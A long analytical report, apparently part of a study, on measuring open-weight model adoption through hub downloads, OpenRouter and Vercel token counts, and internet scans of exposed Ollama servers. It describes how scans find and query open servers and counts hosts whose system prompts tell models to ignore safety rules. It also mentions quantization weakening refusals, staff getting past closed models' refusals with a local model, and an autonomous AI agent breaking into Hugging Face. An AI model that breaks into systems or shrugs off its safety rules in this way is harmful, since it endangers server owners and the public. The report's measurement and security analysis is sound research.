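Scores from different dates are not directly comparable either, because the authors update the cutoffs every quarter. Z.AI's GLM-5 scored 5.93 after seven days, with 362,000 downloads. In September 2026, Interconnects' *Artifacts Hub*, which publishes current scores, listed the later GLM-5.3 at only 3.39 after seven days, although it had more downloads (410,100). If both models are in the largest size class, the cutoff for that class had roughly doubled, from about 61,000 downloads to 121,000.

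An early score can also mislead. Lambert and Brand describe DeepSeek V3.2 as an underperformer, with 648,000 downloads after 90 days and a score of 0.59. Their list for 23 May 2026 gives it 16 million downloads, the fourth-highest total among models with more than 250 billion parameters. The model was less than 180 days old at the time, so it must have gained over 15 million downloads in under three months. It may have become popular late, or one large automated system may have started fetching it, and the data would look the same in either case.

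### Different totals for Qwen

The choice of models, dates and platforms can change a family's total several times over.

| Period | Who counted | Qwen downloads |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 to March 2026 | Lambert and Brand, whole tracked family | 942.1 million |
| All time to 23 May 2026 | Sum of 27 Qwen models in Lambert and Brand's top-ten lists | 1.32 billion |
| About six months to August 2026 | Alibaba | over 3 billion |

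Growth could account for most of the difference between the first two rows. Qwen had 153.6 million downloads in February 2026, more than twice the combined total of eight other major developers. At that rate, the Qwen family's total downloads would have reached about 1.36 billion by late May. But the second row covers only 27 models, so the full total for that date must have been higher.

Alibaba's claim, which Fortune reported from a company statement, amounts to about 500 million downloads a month, over three times the February rate. Part of the difference is probably because Alibaba counts downloads from all platforms, not just Hugging Face. The company may also include derivatives, and demand may have risen after February. Like Alibaba's count of derivatives, the figure is hard to interpret without the counting rule.

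Fortune reported Alibaba's figure of 3 billion downloads for Qwen alongside Hugging Face's 2026 figures of 418 million for Google and 227 million for Meta. Alibaba's number covers more platforms and a different period, so these figures don't show that people download Qwen seven times as often as Google's models.

Even an undisputed total would include many downloads of very small models. Six members of the Qwen3 family, none with more than 8 billion parameters, had 32.9 million downloads in February 2026, about as many as all the models from OpenAI, Nvidia, Mistral and three other developers combined. Small models like these are the most likely to run on a phone or laptop, and the ones programmers most often use in automated tests.

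### A few repositories get nearly all the downloads

Hugging Face's summer 2026 report, as described by 华尔街见闻, found that 1.5% of model repositories receive 99.2% of downloads. The hub had 2.96 million public model repositories at the end of July, so about 44,000 of them account for nearly all downloads. People created about 2 million repositories, including datasets and apps, in the first ten months of 2026, according to 凤凰网's account of the fall report.

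To measure how far a few developers dominate, Longpre and colleagues used the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which economists use to judge how concentrated a market is:

*H* = *s*₁² + *s*₂² + … + *s*ₙ²,

where each *s* is one developer's share of downloads. Four developers with a quarter each give 0.25. If one has 70% and the other three have 10% each, the index rises to 0.52, because squaring gives the largest share the most weight.

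Downloads became much less concentrated among a few developers after the image generator Stable Diffusion was released in 2022, when thousands of hobbyists began publishing adapters and modified models. Before then, Google, Meta and OpenAI together accounted for 40% to 60% of downloads. By 2025, more than half were of models from developers outside the top 20. Concentration then began to rise again as DeepSeek and Qwen grew.

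Most of these downloads are for models other than chatbots. In the study's sample of popular models, 33% of downloads went to models that convert text into numbers for searching or sorting, 22% to models that write text and 19% to image generators. Among models of known size, those with fewer than a billion parameters account for 83% of all-time downloads, and those with more than 100 billion account for 1%. The average model downloaded in 2025 had 20.8 billion parameters, but the median had 406 million, because a few very large models raise the average.

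The most extreme case is all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small model that developers use to find sentences with similar meanings. It received 1.55 billion downloads in seven months of 2026, according to a summary of Hugging Face's figures by baeke.info (2026). That is about 85 downloads per second, too many to be explained by people clicking on links. The seven-month total is also about 70% of what Longpre and colleagues counted for the entire hub over five years, after removing repeats. No model released in 2026 was among the 25 most downloaded.

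The concentration figures therefore count download requests, a large but unknown share of which come from automated systems. They are also a poor guide to where misuse is likely. If a model with its safeguards removed has 150 downloads, it barely affects a total in the billions, but 150 people may have copies of it.

### Coding agents as downloaders

AI coding agents such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor have recently begun downloading models too. They write and run software with little supervision, and they search the hub for models as part of that work. Hugging Face publishes a dataset showing each agent's monthly share of this traffic. When an agent uses the hub's own software library, its requests include the agent's name.

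These agents had made tens of millions of requests by the time Hugging Face described the dataset. That is small compared with the download count for all-MiniLM-L6-v2, and many of the requests were not downloads, since agents also upload datasets and start training runs. The dataset gives percentages instead of absolute numbers, so researchers can't use it to subtract agent downloads from a model's count. In June 2026 more than a third of the labelled traffic came from agents that the hub listed only as "unknown". An agent that fetches a file with some other tool may not carry a label.

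AI agents make it harder to say what a download represents. A programmer choosing between five models might read about them all and download one. An agent given the same task can download and test all five in a few minutes, adding five downloads for one eventual user. But an agent may also install a model that someone then uses every day, so excluding all agent downloads would miss some real use.

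### Who controls the logs

Hugging Face keeps much more detailed records than its public download counts. Paying organisations can see daily totals for their own repositories, according to Hugging Face's documentation. For a further fee, the largest customers can get a record of every request. Each line gives the request's time and type, the country, region or city it came from, and the software that made it. It also includes a scrambled version of the user's account or internet address, so the publisher can recognise repeat visits without learning who the visitor is.

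With these logs, Alibaba could estimate how many different users downloaded Qwen from its own pages, excluding requests from known testing software. But the logs cover only Alibaba's own repositories. If somebody else uploads a copy of Qwen with its safeguards removed, requests for that copy belong to the uploader's account, and Alibaba sees only the public download count.

Outside researchers need Hugging Face's cooperation to study download history, because the public can see only a model's downloads for the past 30 days and its running total. Longpre and colleagues could use the internal records because four of the nine authors work for the company, and Lambert and Brand got their older data by asking for it.

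Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, announced on 3 September 2026 that Nvidia had agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia acquires Hugging Face for $12.93 billion* presented this as Nvidia gaining control of a major distribution platform, although Nvidia had announced only an agreement. Huang (2026), in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, promised that the hub would remain open to every model developer and that nobody would have to use Nvidia's hardware.

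Nvidia and its rival AMD each released more than 200 model repositories on Hugging Face in the first seven months of 2026, far more than any other organisation, according to 华尔街见闻. If the sale goes through, Nvidia will own the request records for its own and its competitors' models, and it will decide which researchers can study those records.

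## Token counts from services that host open models

A company that runs open-weight models for customers can record when and how much each model is used, which a hub's download counts don't show. Most such companies keep these records private, but OpenRouter publishes a summary of its own. It offers developers hundreds of open and closed models through a single account and forwards each request to a company that runs the chosen one. Its totals of tokens processed by each model are the main public check on what download counts suggest about use. OpenRouter lists CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, among those who have used its data to measure adoption.

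### What OpenRouter records

When someone writes to a character in a storytelling app, the app may send the conversation to OpenRouter, which passes it to a host and returns the reply. OpenRouter logs the time, the model, the host, the number of tokens sent and received, and whether the model called an outside tool. It can also see whether a customer comes back, which download counts can't show. Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) found in *State of AI* that some people who first tried DeepSeek R1 in April 2025 stopped using it and returned about three months later.

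OpenRouter has millions of users, and more than half of its usage comes from outside the United States. An account may belong to a single programmer or to an app with a million users.

OpenRouter shares part of its log with anyone who has an account. Its *Data API* gives daily token totals since January 2025 for the 50 most used models and combines all the others in one row. It leaves out private models and the traffic of customers who have asked for no data to be retained. People who misuse models have more reason to make that request, so the public figures probably cover misuse less well than ordinary use.

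Tokens measure the amount of text a model processes, which is a poor guide to the number of people using it. Chat software normally sends the whole conversation again with every new message. If each exchange adds *m* tokens, a conversation of *n* exchanges uses

*m* + 2*m* + … + *nm* = *m* × *n*(*n* + 1) ÷ 2.

If each question and its answer total 400 tokens, a conversation of 50 such exchanges contains 20,000 tokens of text but uses 510,000, because the app resends the earlier messages with each new question. Apps that drop old messages use fewer. Coding tools similarly resend large parts of a program. Different developers' models also divide text into tokens differently, so OpenRouter warns against directly comparing their token counts.

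### Role-play and programming

Aubakirova and colleagues studied more than 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic, mostly from November 2024 to November 2025. They work for OpenRouter and for a16z, a venture capital firm that has invested in OpenRouter. OpenRouter takes a fee of about 5%, according to Sacra's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year*, so it gains when developers use many models through one intermediary, and the paper recommends much the same. This financial interest is no reason to doubt the token counts, but outsiders can't check how OpenRouter sorted requests by purpose, because the text is private.

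The authors did not see the text either. They worked from labels that OpenRouter produced in three steps:

1. OpenRouter takes a random sample of about 0.25% of requests, using only customers who have agreed to share data in return for lower prices.
2. Software passes up to the first 1,000 characters of each prompt to Google's text classifier, which returns topic labels with a confidence between 0 and 1. It discards labels below 0.5.
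3. The remaining labels go into broad categories. "Role-play" combines role-playing games, creative dialogue and everything that Google's classifier labels "Adult".

By this method, role-play accounted for about 52% of the tokens that open-weight models processed, and programming for 15% to 20%. The mix varied widely between developers.

| Models | Role-play | Programming |
|---|---|---|
| All open-weight | about 52% | 15–20% |
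| Chinese open-weight | about 33% | about 39%, including technology |
| DeepSeek | often over two thirds, including casual chat and entertainment | small |
| Qwen | varied from week to week | 40–60% |

The DeepSeek row seems inconsistent with the row above it. DeepSeek processed about 60% of the tokens of the leading Chinese families over the year, and its users' heavy role-play should have raised the Chinese average for role-play above 33%. The 33% figure may describe only the last weeks of the study, after Qwen and others had grown.

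Across open and closed models together, 15.4% of role-play tokens had the "Adult" label. If the share is the same for open models alone, adult role-play made up about 8% of their traffic (0.52 × 0.154). The label doesn't separate legal erotica from illegal material.

The paper suggests that people choose open models for role-play because these models often have looser content filters. That is plausible, but request records don't include people's reasons. Price would also explain the pattern, since role-play uses a great many tokens and open models are cheap. Both leading categories involve resending long texts, so their shares of tokens are probably larger than their shares of users.

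The sample is big enough. OpenRouter handled 7.18 trillion tokens in one week of November 2025, and the average request had about 5,400, so there were roughly 1.3 billion requests. A sample of 0.25% would contain over 3 million of them. The number of requests also measures exposure, so it can be used as the denominator in a rate of harm, although it covers only one service and includes closed models.

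A bigger problem is that the classifier reads only the first 1,000 characters of a prompt. By late 2025 the average prompt had more than 6,000 tokens, or around 24,000 characters of English, so that was about 4% of it. In a role-play app that part is likely to be the character's description, and the label would then describe the app better than the user's latest message. The scheme also has no category for fraud or hacking, so a phishing email would probably be labeled as business writing and malware as programming. A closed model's developer can search conversations for attempted misuse, but these labels were not designed for that.

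### OpenRouter's growth in 2026

OpenRouter processed 210 trillion tokens in the week to 22 November 2026, 29 times as many as a year earlier, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). At that rate, it processes as many tokens as the study covered, 100 trillion, about every three and a half days. One DeepSeek model, V4.1-Flash-1017, accounted for 65 trillion of the week's tokens. Six Chinese models in the top nine together processed 111 trillion, or 53% of the platform's total.

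The role-play figure is therefore probably out of date. In late 2025, open models had about a third of OpenRouter's traffic, or about 2.4 trillion tokens a week, and role-play made up about half of that, or 1.2 trillion. Even if role-play had grown tenfold by November 2026, to 12 trillion, it would equal only 13% of that month's traffic for the three leading models, two from DeepSeek and one from Z.AI. OpenRouter has since introduced new task labels in four broad groups (code, data, agents and general), so role-play no longer has its own group.

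Some of the growth came from free use. Dataconomy reported that free offers, including one by the coding tool Cline, had raised the token totals of MiniMax M2.5. OpenRouter ranks free versions separately, and its *LLM Rankings* for the week to 6 September 2026 show two in the top ten, MiniMax M3 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, which processed 8.7 trillion tokens free of charge. But use by paying customers grew too, rising 44-fold between the weeks of 5 January and 16 November, while their spending rose 7.6-fold, according to EconoTimes' *OpenRouter Paid Token Use Rose 44-Fold as Average Prices Fell* (2026).

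Open models have gained share as well as volume. According to the investor Tunguz, they accounted for 69.1% of tokens among named models on OpenRouter in June 2026. This count omits models too small to appear by name.

### Vercel's share for open models

Vercel, a company that hosts websites and apps, runs a similar service called AI Gateway, and its figure for the same month was far lower. Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index* (2026) puts open-weight models at 29% of June's tokens, up from 11% in April. DeepSeek alone had 22.6%.

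Part of the gap arises because Vercel's figure includes only four developers that serve their own models on the gateway: DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.AI. It leaves out Qwen, Gemma and gpt-oss, so the true share was higher than 29%. The rest probably reflects different customers. Vercel's are companies with finished products, while OpenRouter also attracts people who want to try the newest model.

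Vercel's data also show how much the choice of unit matters. In June, open-weight models had

- 29% of tokens,
- under 4% of spending,
- about one in eight enterprise customers (counting every open-weight model, whoever served it).

The first two figures imply that a token from an open model cost about a tenth as much as one from a closed model. Kitson (2026) reports in *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* that the open share of tokens had reached 56% by August. Yet closed models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google hold nine of the top ten places in Vercel's *AI model leaderboards*, which count the teams using each model between mid-August and mid-November. A few customers with very large workloads appear to account for much of the open models' traffic, so a rise in tokens doesn't necessarily mean that many more companies are using open models.

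### Models with many tokens and few downloads

In their ATOM report, Lambert and Brand compared downloads with OpenRouter's token totals and found some very large differences. Xiaomi released MiMo-V2-Flash, a model with 309 billion parameters, in December 2025. By January 2026 it accounted for 27.2% of open-model tokens on OpenRouter, but they found no comparable rise in its downloads.

This can happen because most people use a model of that size through a host, and each host needs to download it only once.

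Two newer models make a cleaner comparison because they came out two days apart, in late August 2026. Interconnects listed both in early September.

| Model | Tokens per day on OpenRouter | Downloads |
|---|---|---|
| Tencent's Hy4 preview | 1.9 trillion | 6,400 |
| Z.AI's GLM-5.3-Flash | 1.8 trillion | 761,400 |

Hy4 preview and GLM-5.3-Flash had almost the same traffic, but GLM-5.3-Flash had 119 times as many downloads. Size may explain some of the difference, since Hy4 preview has 770 billion parameters and GLM-5.3-Flash has 320 billion. Still, downloads alone would not have shown that Hy4 preview was one of the most heavily used models on the platform.

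### Why Llama's share fell to zero

By contrast, Meta's Llama was still being downloaded after its share of open-model tokens in the ATOM report fell from 37.4% in January 2025 to zero by August. Its cumulative downloads rose from 323.7 million in September 2025 to 476 million by March 2026, or about 25 million a month.

The zero results from how OpenRouter supplied the data. It gave Lambert and Brand figures for only the ten most used open models each month, so any model ranked lower counts as zero. The cutoff can be high. In the week to 6 September 2026, the tenth model on OpenRouter's public ranking processed 2.35 trillion tokens, so under such a rule a model that processed 2 trillion that week would have been recorded as zero. The rule most undercounts families with several moderately popular models, because it ranks each model separately.

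Llama had substantial use on OpenRouter over the longer period. Aubakirova and colleagues place Meta third among developers of open models, with 3.96 trillion tokens between November 2024 and November 2025. It is unclear how much of that came after July. OpenRouter's daily data now cover the top 50 models for all of 2025, so a researcher could look up where Llama ranked in August.

If MiMo-V2-Flash's 27.2% is also a share of the top ten models' combined tokens, its share of all open-model traffic was smaller.

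### Do downloads and tokens agree?

Researchers disagree about which measure to trust. Longpre and colleagues rejected OpenRouter's figures, arguing that its models and customers are too limited and that the figures favour models with no API (paid online access) anywhere else. They prefer filtered download counts. Lambert and Brand use both kinds of data, which they consider strongly correlated.

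Token counts support Lambert and Brand's finding that Chinese models are well ahead, even though they measure something quite different from downloads or derivatives. Chinese models had 72.7% of open-model tokens on OpenRouter in January 2026. They also received about 62% of the downloads that Lambert and Brand tracked in the year to March 2026, and 70% of new derivatives in February 2026 were based on them.

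The agreement is much weaker for individual developers. The next table compares the study's token totals with the ATOM report's cumulative downloads. The periods don't match exactly, because the download counts run to January 2026 for DeepSeek and Mistral and to about March for the others.

| Developer | Tokens, Nov 2024–Nov 2025 | Downloads by early 2026 | Tokens per download |
|---|---|---|---|
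| DeepSeek | 14.37 trillion | 128.2 million | 112,000 |
| Qwen | 5.59 trillion | 942.1 million | 5,900 |
| Meta | 3.96 trillion | 476.0 million | 8,300 |
| Mistral | 2.92 trillion | 124.3 million | 23,500 |
| OpenAI | 1.65 trillion | 79.0 million | 20,900 |

The ordinary correlation between the two columns of totals is −0.06, or practically none. Comparing only the order of the developers gives a better result. If *d* is the difference between a developer's two ranks and *n* the number of developers, the rank correlation is

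1 − 6 × Σ*d*² ÷ (*n*(*n*² − 1)) = 1 − 36 ÷ 120 = 0.7.

With just five developers, about 12% of random orderings would match at least this well, so the data are too weak to support the description "strongly correlated".

Much of the mismatch comes from model size. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters account for about 75% of the downloads counted in the ATOM report, and Qwen leads that group. DeepSeek's best-known models are very large, and people mostly use them through hosts. Among models with more than 250 billion parameters, DeepSeek also leads in downloads, with 47% of them. Comparing models of similar size therefore removes some of the mismatch, but not all of it, as Hy4 preview and MiMo-V2-Flash show.

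Longpre and colleagues' objection about models unavailable elsewhere doesn't fit the recent data well, because DeepSeek, Z.AI and OpenAI all sell access directly and had models among OpenRouter's top four in early September 2026. The researchers' objection about limited customers is much stronger. OpenRouter and Vercel gave very different shares for open models in the same month, and both services are much smaller than some of the hosts.

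*How big is the open model economy today?* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Fireworks, one of those hosts, serves more than 40 trillion tokens a day through models customised by its customers alone. By comparison, OpenRouter's entire traffic, including closed models, was about 30 trillion tokens a day in November. Many of the customised models at Fireworks are probably private derivatives that appear in no family tree and have no public download count. Lambert, who co-wrote the ATOM report, now calls all measurements of open-model adoption "incredibly imprecise".

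Even after filtering, download counts can't show how many people a host serves from a single copy. Token counts are better evidence of how heavily people use hosted copies, while download counts are better evidence of who might hold a copy.

Neither measure reveals much about small models on people's own computers. Aubakirova and colleagues found that models with fewer than 15 billion parameters were losing share on OpenRouter. *The Misunderstood Small Model Market*, published by Mozilla.ai, objects that such models run on ordinary hardware through local runners, so OpenRouter has no record of most of their use. Aubakirova and colleagues concede this, and accept that total use of small models may have grown while their share on OpenRouter fell.

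## Local copies: quantized models and 175,000 exposed Ollama servers

The quantized copies that people run at home often come from a third party who downloads the developer's 16-bit weights, rounds them to about 4 bits each and uploads the result, usually as a GGUF file. GGUF comes from llama.cpp, a free program for running language models on ordinary computers. Ollama and LM Studio both use llama.cpp's code.

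Georgi Gerganov wrote the first version of llama.cpp in one evening in 2023 because he wanted to run a 4-bit copy of Llama on a MacBook. Simon Willison (2026) recalls that Meta's code for Llama needed an Nvidia graphics card. In February 2026, the people who maintain llama.cpp, the main software for running quantized copies, joined Hugging Face, the largest hub for such copies. They will work for Nvidia if it completes its purchase of Hugging Face.

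### The repackagers

Longpre and colleagues found that three repackaging accounts together received over a fifth of recent downloads. The largest, lmstudio-community, prepares files for LM Studio. The second, comfy, had 5.4% of downloads and serves users of ComfyUI, an image and video program. The third, mlx-community, had 2.6% and converts models for Apple's computers.

Two of the ten most downloaded new models in Longpre and colleagues' data were very small chat models, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2.5 0.5B, in a 4-bit format for MLC, software that can run a language model inside a web browser. Some of these downloads may therefore come from people who opened a web page and never knew they had downloaded a model.

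Model developers make few of these conversions. Alibaba's Qwen team had published 54 of the 28,531 GGUF conversions of Qwen models on the hub, according to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a summary of the hub's summer report. Many of the others probably duplicate each other or convert other people's fine-tunes, which the Qwen team would have no reason to publish. But someone who searches the hub for a Qwen model to run at home will mostly find files made by people outside the Qwen team.

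The number of conversions is growing quickly, but the measured rate depends on what is counted. Clément Delangue (2026), Hugging Face's chief executive, counted 176,000 public GGUF models in May 2026. People had added about 5,100 a month from October to February and about 9,200 a month in March and April. If April's pace continued, the total grew by roughly 40% between January and July. The AI Wire reports growth of 464% over the same seven months for repositories "declaring the gguf library". An increase that large doesn't fit the monthly additions, so the figure probably counts a label that uploaders have only recently begun to use.

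### What the makers of local runners know

When someone runs a model locally, the conversation normally stays on their machine. Ollama says it doesn't receive prompts sent to local models, and LM Studio can work offline. Neither company appears to publish figures on how much people use each model.

Ollama shows how many times people have "pulled" each model from its library. A pull is a download, so these counts have the same weaknesses as other download counts. Hugging Face's figures also leave them out, because the files come from Ollama's servers. LM Studio gets its files from Hugging Face, which helps explain why lmstudio-community ranks so high there. Hugging Face's data on home use are therefore much better for LM Studio than for Ollama.

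In August 2026 Hugging Face (2026) announced that Qwen "leads local inference, followed by Gemma". Inference means running a model, which the company can't observe on a private machine, so the ranking presumably rests on downloads or conversions of files meant for local use. Since June 2026, Hugging Face (2026) has let people list their hardware and see only the models that will fit on it. Those settings could show the company which machines people hope to use, but not what they do with them.

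Some owners, however, leave their local runner open to the internet, where outsiders can inspect it.

### How a scan finds an open server

Ollama runs as a server on its owner's computer and by default accepts prompts only from programs on that computer. An owner who wants to use it from a phone or another office can change one setting to allow outside connections. Ollama doesn't require a password, so anyone who finds the address can then use it, unless a firewall or home router blocks them.

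SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, spent 293 days looking for exposed Ollama servers with Censys, a company that maps the public internet.

1. Software tries to connect to public internet addresses on the numbered ports where programs listen. Ollama normally uses port 11434. Censys' *Ollama Drama* (2025) found more than a quarter of open servers on other ports, so a scan of the usual port alone would miss them.
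2. When a server answers, the software checks whether the reply looks like Ollama's.
3. It asks for a list of installed models. Ollama returns each model's name, file size, family, number of parameters and quantization level.
4. Further requests return the standing instructions attached to a model (its system prompt), the features that the model supports, and the names of any models currently in memory.

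None of these steps makes the model generate text. In September 2025 Censys went further and sent two questions to about 10,600 open servers, one about their purpose and one about their prompt. About 1,570 (15%) responded to at least one. The rest may have been too slow, too small to run the models on their disks, or not real Ollama servers.

The answers are among the few direct signs of what people do with local copies. After grouping similar replies to the question about prompts, Censys still had 812 groups, many of them stock introductions. When asked about purpose, one server produced a Bible verse in Portuguese, and many others described helping people with their mental health.

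A model's description of itself can also be wrong. One reply identified the model as ChatGPT, "based on the GPT‑4 architecture", but OpenAI has never released GPT-4's weights. That server was probably running gpt-oss, which generated the false detail.

### Why the counts range from 1,570 to 175,108

SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, published in January 2026, reports 175,108 Ollama hosts in 130 countries. Each host is an internet address. Many internet providers change their customers' addresses from time to time, so one home computer could appear as dozens of hosts over the study's 293 days.

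The researchers recorded 7.23 million observations, each of which is one sighting of one host. These were very unevenly spread. (The last two columns below follow from the percentages that SentinelLABS gives.)

| How often the scan saw a host | Share of hosts | Hosts | Sightings per host |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 100 times | 13% | about 23,000 | 241 |
| 2 to 100 times | 51% | about 89,000 | 19 |
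| Once | 36% | about 63,000 | 1 |

The 23,000 hosts in the top row account for nearly 76% of the sightings. SentinelLABS says they generate most of the "activity", but this means only that they were online and reachable when scanned. A server left switched on would count as very active even if nobody had used it for months.

The total of 175,108 is much larger than Censys's count mainly because it includes every host that appeared, even briefly, over nearly ten months. The 7.23 million sightings over 293 days average about 24,700 a day. If the scanner normally saw each available host once a day, roughly 24,700 were open on a typical day, close to the 21,100 Censys found on one day in September 2025.

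Censys then removed every host with more than 45 services as a suspected honeypot, which reduced its count from 21,100 to about 10,600. Honeypots are decoy servers that security researchers set up to attract attackers and study what they do, and they often imitate many programs at once. Censys found more than half of its Ollama hosts on one Amazon network, where over 70% of hosts offered 49 or more services. At Hetzner, the next largest provider, no host offered more than 26.

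This crude rule would miss a decoy that imitates only Ollama and discard a real server that runs dozens of programs. But the gap between Amazon and Hetzner is so wide that most excluded hosts probably were decoys. SentinelLABS doesn't describe a similar step, although Censys was its partner. If decoys made up the same share of its daily sightings, the number of real servers open on a typical day would be closer to 12,000 than 25,000.

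| What was counted | Hosts |
|---|---|
| Seen at least once in 293 days (SentinelLABS) | 175,108 |
| Seen more than 100 times (SentinelLABS) | about 23,000 |
| Open on one day in September 2025 (Censys) | 21,100 |
| The same, without suspected decoys (Censys) | about 10,600 |
| Of those, answered a question (Censys) | about 1,570 |

These counts are compatible. The top row is the one to use for how many addresses have ever exposed a model, while the rows near the bottom are a better starting point for estimating how many working models a stranger could use on a given day.

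The counting method also affects where the servers appear to be. Cloud companies dominate Censys's one-day count. In the 293-day total, 56% of hosts are on the networks of telecom companies, which include home internet providers, as we would expect if rented servers stay on at one address while home machines come and go. But a second SentinelLABS classification put 32% of hosts on telecom and residential networks and another 32% with the largest cloud companies. Depending on the method, 16% to 19% of hosts had no classification. The share in people's homes is therefore uncertain even for servers that the researchers could examine directly.

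### What the servers had on them

Llama was the most common model family, followed by Qwen2 and Gemma2, whether SentinelLABS counted hosts, sightings or days online. These names match Ollama's model labels, which describe a model's architecture rather than who made it. Mistral 7B, for example, is labeled "llama" because its design is almost the same as Llama's.

Counting models by architecture can be misleading, as DeepSeek shows. The most common reply to Censys's question about prompts, at 9%, was an introduction from DeepSeek-R1, yet DeepSeek is not among the three leading families. The full R1 has 671 billion parameters, too many for almost any home computer. Most people who run "DeepSeek-R1" locally use one of the small versions that DeepSeek made by training Qwen and Llama models on R1's answers. A scan that identifies models by architecture counts these as Qwen or Llama.

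The order also differs from Hugging Face's 2026 ranking, in which Qwen and Gemma lead. Llama's share may have fallen between the scan and the ranking, as it did among new derivatives. Old copies probably also contribute to the difference. Hugging Face's spring report put the average period of interest in an open model at about six weeks, with a peak almost immediately after release. Copies can stay on disk after interest fades, so a scan includes models people installed in past years as well as those they choose now.

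Most of the models were small enough to run on ordinary hardware. Models with 8 to 14 billion parameters were the most common, on 26% of hosts, and Censys found that 87% of running models took up 10 GB or less. About 1% took up more than 50 GB, and a few more than 500 GB, which suggests that an organisation with expensive equipment was running them.

The Q4_K_M format was on 48% of hosts. It stores most weights in 4 bits, in small groups that each have their own scaling factor, and keeps some of the more sensitive weights at higher precision. Across all models, 72% were in some 4-bit format and 19% were in 16 bits. SentinelLABS attributes the preference for 4 bits to the limits of common hardware. Ollama's default may be just as important, because it normally supplies Q4_K_M when a user asks for a popular model without naming a format. Some of the 16-bit copies are probably document-search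 models that are small enough to run without compression.

#### The 48% that can call tools

More than 48% of hosts listed support for tool calling, which lets a model use other software to search the web, read a file or run code. SentinelLABS considers this the most serious risk it found and describes 38% of hosts as set up to connect with other software.

The scan doesn't show that the exposed servers can carry out actions, because Ollama lists tool calling as a feature whenever a model comes with a template for requesting it, whether or not the owner has connected any tools. When a model requests a tool call, Ollama returns the request to the program that sent the prompt, which may or may not carry it out. An outsider who asks an exposed model to delete a file would normally get back a request to delete a file on their own computer.

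The danger is real when the owner has also exposed an application built around the model, such as an assistant that searches company documents. SentinelLABS found combinations of models consistent with such assistants but did not report how many working ones there were. The 48% figure is better read as the share of hosts with a fairly recent model, since many chat models now support tools by default.

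#### The 201 hosts with safety instructions removed

SentinelLABS found 201 hosts (0.11% of the total) whose system prompts used standard "uncensored" wording to tell the model to ignore safety rules. SentinelLABS calls this a minimum because it could see only prompts that servers exposed and counted only wording that followed a known pattern.

The number is a poor estimate of how many hosts had a safety-removed model. People who have edited a model's weights so that it no longer refuses don't need a prompt telling it not to, and a model given such a prompt may still refuse. The scan also collected lists of installed models. Counting the hosts with model names containing "uncensored" or "abliterated" would give a better estimate, but SentinelLABS doesn't report that count.

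### Estimating all local use

It is tempting to work out the number of private installations from the number of exposed ones. If *X* is the number of exposed installations and *s* the share of all installations that are exposed, the total is

*N* = *X* ÷ *s*.

If the 175,108 exposed servers were 1% of all Ollama installations, there would be about 17.5 million installations. If they were 10%, there would be about 1.75 million. Nobody knows the actual share, and the scan can't be used to determine it because it detects only exposed servers.

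The estimate also depends on which count of exposed servers is used as *X*. Dividing Censys's 10,600 by the same shares, 1% and 10%, gives 1.06 million and 106,000. The estimates now run from about 100,000 to 17.5 million, and the range would be wider if the true share were below 1% or above 10%. The share must also cover the same period as the count. The 175,108 were counted over ten months, and more owners have exposed Ollama at some point in that time than are exposing it today, so a survey that asked only about today couldn't be combined with that count.

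A university that knows every computer on its network could measure what share of its Ollama installations can be reached from the internet. It would count the installations from inside the network, then scan the same network from outside. If it found 400 installations and could reach 8 of them from outside, the share would be 2%. Repeating this at a few dozen organisations would give a plausible range for workplaces. Home users would be harder to cover, and their share is probably lower because most home routers block incoming connections unless the owner changes the settings.

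We need the number of requests to turn known harms into a rate, and even a good estimate of installations wouldn't give us that number. If each installation handles between 1 and 100 requests a day, 100,000 installations would handle at least 100,000 requests a day, and 17.5 million would handle up to 1.75 billion.

The scans could narrow this a little. Ollama normally removes a model from memory after five minutes without a request, so a model in memory has probably been used in the last few minutes. Suppose repeated scans find a server's model in memory 10% of the time, or 144 minutes a day. If replies are short, the server must receive at least 144 ÷ 5, or about 29, requests a day. It could receive far more, since a hundred requests in one minute keep the model in memory barely longer than one request does. SentinelLABS recorded which hosts had models running and found about 5,000 that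 were online 87% of the time, with an average of 1.8 models in memory. But owners can set a model to stay in memory permanently, and the hosts that look this busy are the most likely to have done so.

### How exposed servers differ from private ones

Some of the scan's findings should also hold for private machines. A graphics card with 8 GB of memory has the same limits whether or not the machine is exposed to the internet, so private users probably prefer small 4-bit models too. The same few model families are probably popular among them, since they choose from the same libraries.

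Other findings probably don't carry over. Someone has to change a setting to expose Ollama, and people who do so tend to want a shared or permanent service. The scan also covers only Ollama, so a student who opens LM Studio twice a week would not appear in the data. It over-represents rented servers because they don't sit behind a home router. In the United States 18% of exposed hosts were in Virginia, and in China 30% were in Beijing. Both places have many data centres but a much smaller share of their country's population.

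The purposes of private use are the hardest to infer. In 2026, after an autonomous AI agent broke into Hugging Face's systems, the company's staff asked leading closed models to analyse the captured attack code. The models refused, and the staff finished the work with a quantized copy of the open model GLM-5.2 on their own machines, according to The AI Wire. Outsiders know this only because the company chose to describe it. Someone using the same model to write attack code would look no different from outside and would have no reason to publish an account.

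Criminals who are careful about being traced would presumably not leave their own servers open, but they might use other people's. SentinelLABS warns that intruders can generate spam or phishing messages on an exposed server while its owner pays for the electricity, and that traffic from a home address looks trustworthy to many websites. It doesn't report how often this happens. If it is common, some of the use of exposed servers isn't local, and an investigator who traced a fraudulent email to one of them would find the server's owner, who is also a victim.

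### How quantization changes a model's behaviour

Developers normally test the safety of the weights they publish, which are usually 16-bit. Most of the exposed servers ran 4-bit copies, which are slightly different models.

In the simplest form of quantization, each weight *w* becomes

*w*′ = *d* × round(*w* ÷ *d*),

where *d* is the distance between neighbouring allowed values. Four bits allow sixteen values. If a group of weights lies between −0.08 and 0.07, the sixteen values can be 0.01 apart, and no weight moves by more than 0.005. A model has billions of weights, though, and the small errors accumulate as it computes an answer. Usually it still chooses the same next word. When two words are almost equally likely, the rounding can tip the choice, and if those words are "Sorry" and "Sure" at the start of a reply, the model may answer a request that the original would have refused.

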